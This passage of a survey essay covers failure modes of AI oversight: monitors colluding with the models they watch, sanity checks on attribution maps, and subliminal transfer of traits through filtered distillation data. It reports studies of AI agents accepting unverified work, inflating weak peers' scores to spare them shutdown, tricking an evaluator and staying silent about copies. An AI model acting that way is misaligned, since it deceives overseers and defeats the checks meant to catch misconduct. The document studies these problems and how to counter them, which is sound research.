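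A theorem in the same paper shows that transparency adds nothing if each player can change what its program does in ways the other program can't detect. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game. Developers might therefore reduce the risk by telling a watched model as little as possible about its monitor. The theorem is also relevant to tests with planted misconduct. Past tests can make a monitor's promise of silence credible to the watched model, or its honesty credible to developers, only if the monitor can't distinguish a test from a real case.

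These results are hard to extend to language models, which can't normally read each other's weights and don't search for formal proofs. The eight programs were also a small, hand-picked set. Some outcomes depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

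### Copies of one model

Using one model both to do the work and to review it is convenient for developers, but it makes several of these routes to collusion easier. CliqueBot only needs to recognise an exact copy of itself, and a model may be able to infer from its instructions, or from the style of a log, that it is watching a copy of itself. Copies have also had the same training, so if one has acquired a goal that the developers didn't intend, the other probably has too, and they may then have no reason to report each other.

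Copies may also make the same choice because they reason in the same way. If two copies were certain to act alike, the only possible outcomes would be both staying silent, worth 3 to each, and both reporting, worth 1 to each. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as a reason to expect the same choice from its copy. The match is also imperfect in practice, because a monitor and the agent it watches have different instructions and their outputs are partly random. According to *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), earlier experiments found that models from the same family more often made the same choice when they couldn't communicate.

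A monitor can be lenient towards a copy of itself without any strategy to collude. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to judge an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own. A developer who saw only the monitor's lenient scores could easily mistake this bias for collusion.

### Prices that rose without an agreement

The best-known evidence that software can learn to collude comes from pricing. In 2020 Calvano and others simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The sellers didn't communicate and weren't programmed to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the result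 held up when costs, demand or the number of sellers changed. It weakened when all the sellers gave less weight to future profits (a lower discount factor), as the theory of repeated games predicts.

High prices alone don't show that algorithms have learned to punish each other for defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found another cause. They had two Q-learning algorithms play a game in which each starts with two dollars and decides whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$, between 1 and 2, and the players divide it equally. If $g$ is 1.8, the payoffs in dollars are as follows:

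| | The other invests | The other keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Keep the money | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Keeping the money always pays more, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithms had no memory of earlier rounds and couldn't retaliate. When $g$ was low, they learned to keep their money. When $g$ was high, they invested most of the time, in irregular cycles.

The cycles come from the way the algorithms learn. While both invest, each occasionally keeps the money at random and earns slightly more. Eventually one switches to keeping it, and the other soon follows. Both now earn only 2.00, so their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for it still reflect the period when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

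They approximated the process in continuous time and proved that, for algorithms with identical starting estimates, this kind of cooperation can persist only if the rate of random experiments is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

For $g=1.8$, the limit is about 67 per cent. The fraction under the root happens to be $(T-R)/(T-P)$ for this game, which also sets the discount factor needed for collusion in repeated play. A smaller temptation to defect therefore makes both kinds of collusion easier. An experimenter who varied only the payoffs could see the pattern that repeated-game theory predicts, even if the algorithms could not punish anyone.

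The remedies differ, though. Spontaneous coupling disappears if the algorithms update their estimates for all actions at the same speed, and a market designer can encourage this by telling them what the other action would have earned. In repeated-game theory, however, better information about a market often helps colluders, because it lets them detect who has stopped colluding.

Keppo and colleagues tested repeated-game theory on language models. They began with a mathematical model of two sellers who keep prices high until one undercuts the other, then compete from then on. It predicted that collusion would weaken if one seller was less patient than the other or had less data about the market. They then had agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The instructions set each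 agent's patience by specifying how far ahead it should maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient language models | About 0% |
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm that had stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm still learning | 8% |
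| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

Both predictions were correct about the direction of the change, which is good evidence for the theory. But Keppo and colleagues point out that language models have read textbook accounts of competition, so the agents may have behaved as the theory predicts partly because they had read it.

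Other results fit theory less well. Economists generally expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, which was true from three sellers to five but not from two to three. Collusion also persisted when the models differed greatly in size, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following. Keppo and colleagues note that earlier work on human firms found that differences between firms can either disrupt collusion or support it by making one firm the natural leader. Since the theory allowed for both outcomes, it deserves little credit for predicting this one.

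A pricing agent also has a clear reason to collude, because it is instructed to earn profits. A monitor is instructed to report misconduct, so it would collude only if it had some other goal or a reward that conflicted with those instructions.

### Agents that check each other's work

Cahyono studied a closer parallel to monitoring, using a set-up that Shi and others had designed earlier in 2026. Two language models each check a piece of code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rules let them accept it only after seeing the complete record of how the other did it, but the record is too long for the channel between them, so they can follow the rules only by rejecting. The models earn a reward when a verdict correctly reflects whether the work was sound. Most of the work is sound, so accepting usually earns the reward. An episode counts as collusive if both models accept,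 which Shi and others saw in 94 per cent of runs across ten models.

This is a mild form of collusion, because the work the agents approve is usually sound and they have no way to satisfy the rule. It isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, since accepting usually benefits an agent whatever the other one does. But the setup allows a direct test of whether changing the incentive ends collusion. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had begun to collude, then resumed each history under different conditions.

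| Change after collusion began | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

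The percentages are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. If the agents had been maximising their reward, stopping the reward should have had a much larger effect. The penalty results are less damaging to the theory. The penalty was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so an agent that accepted sound work broke even. A larger penalty might have worked better.

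Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion completely. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced only one agent with a fresh copy, the experienced agent still accepted unverified work in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts, while the fresh copy never did. The first result might suggest that shared history sustained the collusion, as in repeated play, but the experienced agent continued even with a partner that had no such history. Cahyono's explanation is that it had come to believe a summary was enough evidence, regardless of its partner. The payoff model leaves out such beliefs because it covers only what agents earn.

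If the reward continued, the newcomer often began to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model, so using different models for the two roles gave only limited protection.

Removing the conflict between the rule and the reward was the most effective change. Cahyono told colluding agents that complete records could now be sent, then made one agent's work faulty. The other agent accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. *PROVE* (2026) reports that training can also help. Its method, which rewards models for relying on verified evidence, cut the share of unverified acceptances in the same set-up from 72.5 to 5.5 per cent, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent.

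Some models protect each other without any reward. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, although its assigned goal didn't include this. In some cases, models acting as critics inflated the scores of weak peers that would otherwise have faced shutdown, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The payoff model can account for this if it includes the value each agent places on the other's survival, but someone has to observe the behaviour first to know that this value should be included.

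### Borrowing from competition law

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers which of the methods governments have long used to break up cartels might work on AI agents. Most of these methods correspond to changing one of the quantities in the repeated game.

| Measure | Example among people | Change in the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
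| Sanctions | In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion | Lowers the value of mutual silence |
| Leniency | MAN revealed that cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Raises the payoff for reporting alone |
| Audits | Regulators search bids for suspicious patterns | Makes a sanction more likely |
| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others unnoticed | Delays punishment for breaking ranks |
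| Staff rotation | Agencies move officials between the firms they oversee | Lowers the chance of meeting again |

The model gives a rough idea of how large such changes would have to be. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the payoffs above, developers can break collusion by checking a random tenth of the cases and imposing a penalty of more than 16 on each agent that stayed silent, or by checking half the cases with a penalty of more than 3.2. Delay also helps. If an agent can report twice before its partner finds out and retaliates, the minimum discount factor for collusion rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

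Penalties have reduced collusion among simple algorithms. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and others in which Q-learning sellers lost reward for pricing above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Cahyono's results suggest that language models may respond less predictably. A language model can read about a penalty without changing its behaviour, whereas a Q-learning algorithm is designed only to maximise its reward.

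Rotation should be much easier with AI than with people, since developers can start a fresh monitor with no memory for every case. That removes the prospect of future favours, but it doesn't help if the monitor and the agent share a goal, or if every monitor is a copy with the same tendency to stay silent.

Leniency raises a similar problem. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding the first agent to report a collusive scheme, which would give each member a reason to confess first. The method relies on agents that put their own reward ahead of the group's, so it would not work on agents that protect a peer without being rewarded for it.

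Sanctions also require someone to punish. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a cartel's decisions to particular people, while a developer may be unable to tell which part of a model's training led to collusion. A company could also alter a sanctioned model slightly and release it as a new one. Overly broad penalties may discourage useful cooperation among agents.

### A warning that came first

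Tirole's model described the general problem in 1985, but only for people. The warning that AI models might agree not to report each other came later. Khullar and colleagues trace it to Carlsmith in 2023 and to Hubinger, Greenblatt and others in 2024, who suggested that a monitor might stay silent if it inferred that it was watching a copy of itself in a real case rather than a test. The experiments on language models that check or score each other followed in 2026.

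Theorists therefore anticipated the flaw, but experiments have found something milder than they feared. Agents have waived a rule they couldn't satisfy, judged their own actions too leniently and inflated their peers' scores. There appears to be no public record of a deployed monitor that recognised serious misconduct and strategically concealed it. However, Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which a purely selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would not do.

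Theoretical argument may be the only way to find the strategic version of this flaw before it does harm, since tests with planted cases may not reveal it. The milder versions were easier to find by experiment, and the experiments also revealed causes that theorists had mostly left out, such as habits that persist after the reward for them ends and loyalty that nobody had asked for.

| Entry | Monitors that might collude |
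|---|---|
| First stated | 1985, Tirole, for human supervisors; by 2023, Carlsmith, for AI models, by argument |
| First derived or shown in a toy model | 1985, a model of human supervisors; 2004, collusion in a single meeting between programs; November 2026, its growth with transparency |
| First measured in the tool on real models | 2026, inflated scores from models acting as critics, and unverified acceptance between agents that check each other |
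| First acted on | By November 2026, *PROVE*, an experimental training method |
| Transmission | Cahyono cites the pricing experiments; no documented link from Tirole to the experiments on language models |
| Specificity | A class of methods that includes the tool in 1985; this tool and this failure by 2024 |
| Counterfactual | Likely within a year for the milder forms; unclear for strategic silence, which ordinary tests might never reveal |
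| Gaps in the record | Possible earlier warnings on forums; companies' unpublished tests of their own monitors |
| Verdict | Theoretical anticipation, with the strategic form still unconfirmed in deployed monitors |

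## Attribution maps that ignore the model

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score intended to show how much that part contributed to a model's prediction. For an image classifier, the map is usually a picture whose brightest pixels have the largest scores. Developers hope such maps will reveal biases and other unintended behaviour. Anyone who reads a map as an explanation assumes that it depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, October 2018) showed that some popular maps hardly depend on it.

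### Gradients, baselines and Shapley values

The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) described an early version. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) showed that the gradient can miss features that matter. Its example is a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output isn't 0.

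Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the distance:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the average slope in the example is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

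Shapley values, which come from game theory, are also complete. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is switched from baseline to input, averaged over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. The result can differ from that of integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, and the first goes from 0 to 1 while the second goes from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, typically uses the training data as its baseline.

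Guided backpropagation, which dates from 2014, computes the gradient backwards from the output to the image but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. The resulting pictures are much sharper than plain gradient maps.

### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. This is a control, like comparing a sparse autoencoder's latents with random directions. Their main example used Inception v3, an image classifier, and a photograph of a junco, a small bird.

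In the second test, which used small pictures of digits and clothes, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
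|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the bird's outline remained | Signs changed, but the digit's outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also stayed almost the same when the weights were random. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't show what the network learned, so it can't reveal faults in that learning. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which involves no model, produced strikingly similar pictures. The maps may have looked convincing because people expect to see the outline of the object.

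The tests can rule a method out, but passing them doesn't show that a map is correct. A map could change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Why some maps stay the same

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They considered a network with one layer of random filters and a random output layer. A filter responds to a patch of the image only if it points roughly the same way as the patch, so the responding filters, on average, point towards the patch. The true gradient multiplies these filters by output weights that are negative as often as positive, then adds them, so they cancel into noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the filters add up to the patch. Together, the patches form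 a copy of the image, whichever class the user asks about.

In a trained network, the early layers filter out some patches, which makes the map cleaner but no more specific to a class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

The problem was more widespread. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that modify the gradient and found that only one, DeepLIFT, took proper account of the later layers. Several of the others pass only positive "relevance" back from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second passes 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second.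 One layer down, the first unit holds 70 or 40 per cent of the relevance, depending on which unit it started from. Five layers down, it holds 57.2 or 57.0 per cent, so the map is nearly the same for either starting point. DeepLIFT avoids this by letting positive and negative relevance mix.

### Objections to the tests

The first objection, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), came in June, before the October paper, and responded to a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly defended integrated gradients, which they had helped invent. The workshop paper had ignored the scores' signs and compared maps by how they ranked the pixels. About 80 per cent of the pixels in the digit images are black, like the baseline, so they score exactly zero in any network, which makes any two maps look alike.

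The correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs. It fell to about 0.4 when they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, roughly what they got by multiplying an image by random numbers. They claimed only that the workshop paper hadn't shown the maps to be untrustworthy, not that the maps were trustworthy.

The October paper reported correlations with and without signs, and said that only guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed outright. It still warned that people could mistake an integrated-gradients map from a randomised network for a real explanation, because the formula multiplies by the image, which preserves its outline. That seems a fair reply, since people usually look at the picture rather than the numbers.

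*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the images. In an ordinary photograph, the main object may stand out in any map, whether or not the network has been trained. The paper therefore used images containing two objects and trained networks to identify one or the other. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps then both highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

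This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation ignores training altogether, but it doesn't show that the method explains particular decisions. Early layers trained to recognise digits could filter out the other object even if the map ignored the final layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that randomise from the output layer down. But Adebayo and colleagues had also randomised one layer at a time, and the guided backpropagation maps still barely changed.

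### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients fared fairly well in this dispute. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, December 2022) proved that integrated gradients and SHAP have a different weakness. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

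A model might use only an applicant's income to estimate their chance of getting a loan. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline income is zero. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution score to equal the model's output at £30,000 minus its output at zero.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| £27,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
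| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £33,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score for income | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

A raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, but income has the same score in both. Models A and C behave identically near £30,000, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score compares the applicant with someone who has no income, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a small raise. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since any such model might depend on income in one of these ways.

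The theorem applies to any two ways a model might behave near an input, and to any rule for telling them apart from the scores. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity its worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1. The result requires part of the baseline to lie outside the region of interest, and a class of models rich enough to join any local behaviour to a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

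This is a worst-case result, and real networks might never look like model B, but wrong signs also occur in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and for suitable baselines, the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. For example, if $n$ is 2, the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, then the score is $0.4a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

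They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution scores predicted how raising a feature would affect the output, or showed which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests may have been unusually hard because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people reading a map look at whole regions.

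The gradient has this advantage even though Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to improve on it. They had turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad map from a badly behaved model. Two of those axioms, completeness and linearity, became the conditions of the impossibility theorem less than six years later.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For instance, to find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark, a developer can change the watermark and run the classifier again. They calculate that, if the output's rate of change has a known limit, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of cases involving ten pixels, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

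### How researchers evaluate attribution now

Recent work mostly checks whether scores predict how the model's output changes when the input changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the evaluator removes the highest-scoring features, and sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator keeps only those features. Some evaluators also test for completeness, but complete methods pass automatically, and the impossibility theorem shows that passing can be weak evidence that a method's scores predict the model's behavior.

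Removing a feature requires putting something in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which attribution method ranks best. Even after a replacement is chosen, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, give conflicting results. A developer could therefore make almost any method look good by choosing a suitable test.

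*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the model as well as the test. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the model saw such changes in training. A model trained on text with missing words should respond more sensibly when an evaluator removes a word.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 sparse autoencoder latents with the effects of changing each latent's activity. In the tests with a linear probe, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP therefore gave a rough idea of which latents mattered, but not of whether they raised or lowered the output.

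### Which came first

Experiments revealed the problem with guided backpropagation before theory did. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested a method that works in the same way. They used it to visualise different neurons in an image classifier and got nearly the same picture each time, even for a random mixture of neurons. They reported the same result for the plain gradient, although Nie and colleagues later found that gradient maps change greatly with the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi also ran a small check with random weights, which suggested that the extent of the highlighted area depended on the network's architecture, not on what it had learned.

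Two theoretical objections followed in 2017, but neither predicted that maps would ignore the model. In March Sundararajan and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation can give a score of zero to a feature that matters. In May *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) examined a linear model with two inputs. The first input contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. A gradient map therefore gives both inputs equal importance, although only one contains the signal. That map reflects the model accurately, so the objection is about what people want from an explanation. Kindermans and colleagues used this analysis to derive a remedy, PatternAttribution, but Sixt and colleagues later found that, like some other methods, it ignores the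 final layers.

Nie and colleagues published their theory in May 2018, five months before the October paper, but they were explaining behaviour that others had already observed. The 2022 theorem exposed a separate flaw. Complete and linear scores do depend on the model, but also on how it behaves far from the input. Others had published counterexamples for Shapley values by 2020, and the theorem generalised the objection. The table below covers only the first flaw, which is that some maps stay much the same whatever the model has learned.

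| Entry | Attribution maps that ignore the model |
|---|---|
| First stated | 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi, from data |
| First derived or shown in a toy model | May 2018, Nie and colleagues, for a network with random weights |
| First measured in the tool on real models | 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi, nearly identical maps for different neurons, in a study of what such maps mean |
| First acted on | June 2018, Sundararajan and Taly, showing positive and negative scores separately for integrated gradients |
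| Transmission | The October 2018 paper cites both earlier works; Been Kim co-wrote the 2017 linear analysis, the 2018 tests and the 2022 theorem |
| Specificity | This tool and this failure |
| Counterfactual | Likely within a year anyway, since two groups were randomising weights by mid-2018 |
| Gaps in the record | A workshop version with broader claims; a later correction to the proof by Nie and colleagues |
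| Verdict | Mixed, with experiment first: deliberate tests found the flaw, and theory then explained it |

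## Filtered training data that still carries unwanted traits

Developers use attribution maps to look for faults in a trained model, whereas they screen data before training to try to prevent faults. They check each training example with fixed rules, a language model acting as a judge, or both, and remove the examples that look harmful.

Screening is especially attractive when one model writes the training data for another. In distillation, a common way to make smaller or cheaper models, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. If the teacher has a bad habit, developers can delete the outputs that show it and train the student on the rest. This tacitly assumes that outputs that look clean can't pass on the habit, but in July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that they sometimes can.

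### Numbers from a model that loved owls

Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The second copy was not given the instruction about owls, but it came to prefer owls too.

Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That student is a better baseline than the same model before training, because any training on numbers might change what a model says about animals.

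The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In a more worrying version, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher and also removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful outputs.

In another comparison, transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, which suggested that the numbers had no hidden meaning. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the study, explains that if people associated certain numbers with owls, a model from Meta should have learned that association too, since companies train their models on similar text.

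### One small step from a shared start

The same paper contains a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step can't move it away from the trait, and will usually move it closer.

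A simplified version needs only two lists of numbers. The list $g$ records how much a small increase in each parameter would strengthen the model's preference for owls, and $h$ records how much it would raise the score the model gives to writing "7" next. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives $g\cdot h$, which measures how entangled the preference and the score are.

1. The teacher changes its parameters by $\varepsilon g$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Its score for "7" changes by $\varepsilon(g\cdot h)$.
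2. Training pushes the student to close that gap, so its parameters change by $\eta\varepsilon(g\cdot h)h$, where $\eta$ is the size of its step.
3. The student's preference for owls therefore changes by

$$\eta\varepsilon(g\cdot h)^2$$

If loving owls makes a teacher model write fewer 7s, then learning to write fewer 7s makes the student model love owls slightly more. With many outputs, the student's preference changes by a sum of squares, which can't cancel each other out because squares are never negative. In this simplified setting, a filter can remove some of the squares but can't make the total negative.

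A different model has its own lists, $g'$ and $h'$, and the last step becomes $\eta\varepsilon(g\cdot h)(g'\cdot h')$, which can be positive or negative. Suppose there are two parameters, with $g=(1,1)$, $h=(2,-1)$ and both step sizes equal to 0.1. The teacher's preference rises by 0.2 and its score for "7" by 0.1. A student with the same lists moves by $(0.02,-0.01)$, and its preference rises by 0.01. If the student instead had $h'=(-2,1)$, its preference would fall by 0.01. Over many outputs, these increases and decreases may largely cancel unless the two models are entangled in similar ways.

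### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives the direction of one step, not the size of the final effect, and it allows for no effect if $g\cdot h$ is zero. Real distillation takes many steps, during which the entanglement can change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that the proof is best read as applying to models near their shared starting point. A teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

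The best-known experiment also differs from the theorem's setup. The theorem concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed, but the owl-loving GPT-4.1 teacher had the same parameters as its student and differed only in its prompt.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the later steps on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student from the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's spare outputs, using images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, although it had never trained on one.

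The step that best copied the spare outputs also helped with digits about 78 per cent of the time, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the two directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance, though the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This tiny bias was therefore enough to teach the student digits. Removing it required knowing which trait to look for, so the method isn't a general defence.

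Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) extended the algebra to many steps for networks of this kind. They found that part of the guaranteed alignment remains, alongside other terms that may be positive or negative.

### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered an explanation for cases where the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. A steering vector is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's activations. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, and that a student trained on numbers written by the prompted teacher learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. Removing the student's vector eliminated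 more than half of the effect.

This also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, when an animal's vector failed to shift the original model's preferences, the preference for that animal generally failed to transfer too. This pattern can't be predicted from the theorem alone.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a restricted correction to them. The correction's rank determines how flexible it is. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

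In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the first finding came from the training settings. Lower LoRA ranks need larger learning rates, and once they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats named cats 87 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 3 per cent with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when they used far more data, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

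Their result is awkward for developers, who might expect constraints on training to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the preference may be the simplest way for a student model to match the numbers.

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends on context. In one test, they trained a student with the standard system prompt of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers with that prompt and 13 per cent with no system prompt. A developer who tested the student only without a system prompt could easily miss the trait.

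### Replications and related models

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for its control. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. The theorem rules out such a reversal for a single small training step, but not for a whole training run.

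They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a screen that judges one sequence at a time could barely tell them apart. According to lecture notes from MIT, small differences can still add up over a large dataset, and the data amplify tendencies that the student already has.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in some models much of the signal was how often each number appeared. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but did not depend on the prompt or the preceding numbers. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer remained in the small Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo models.

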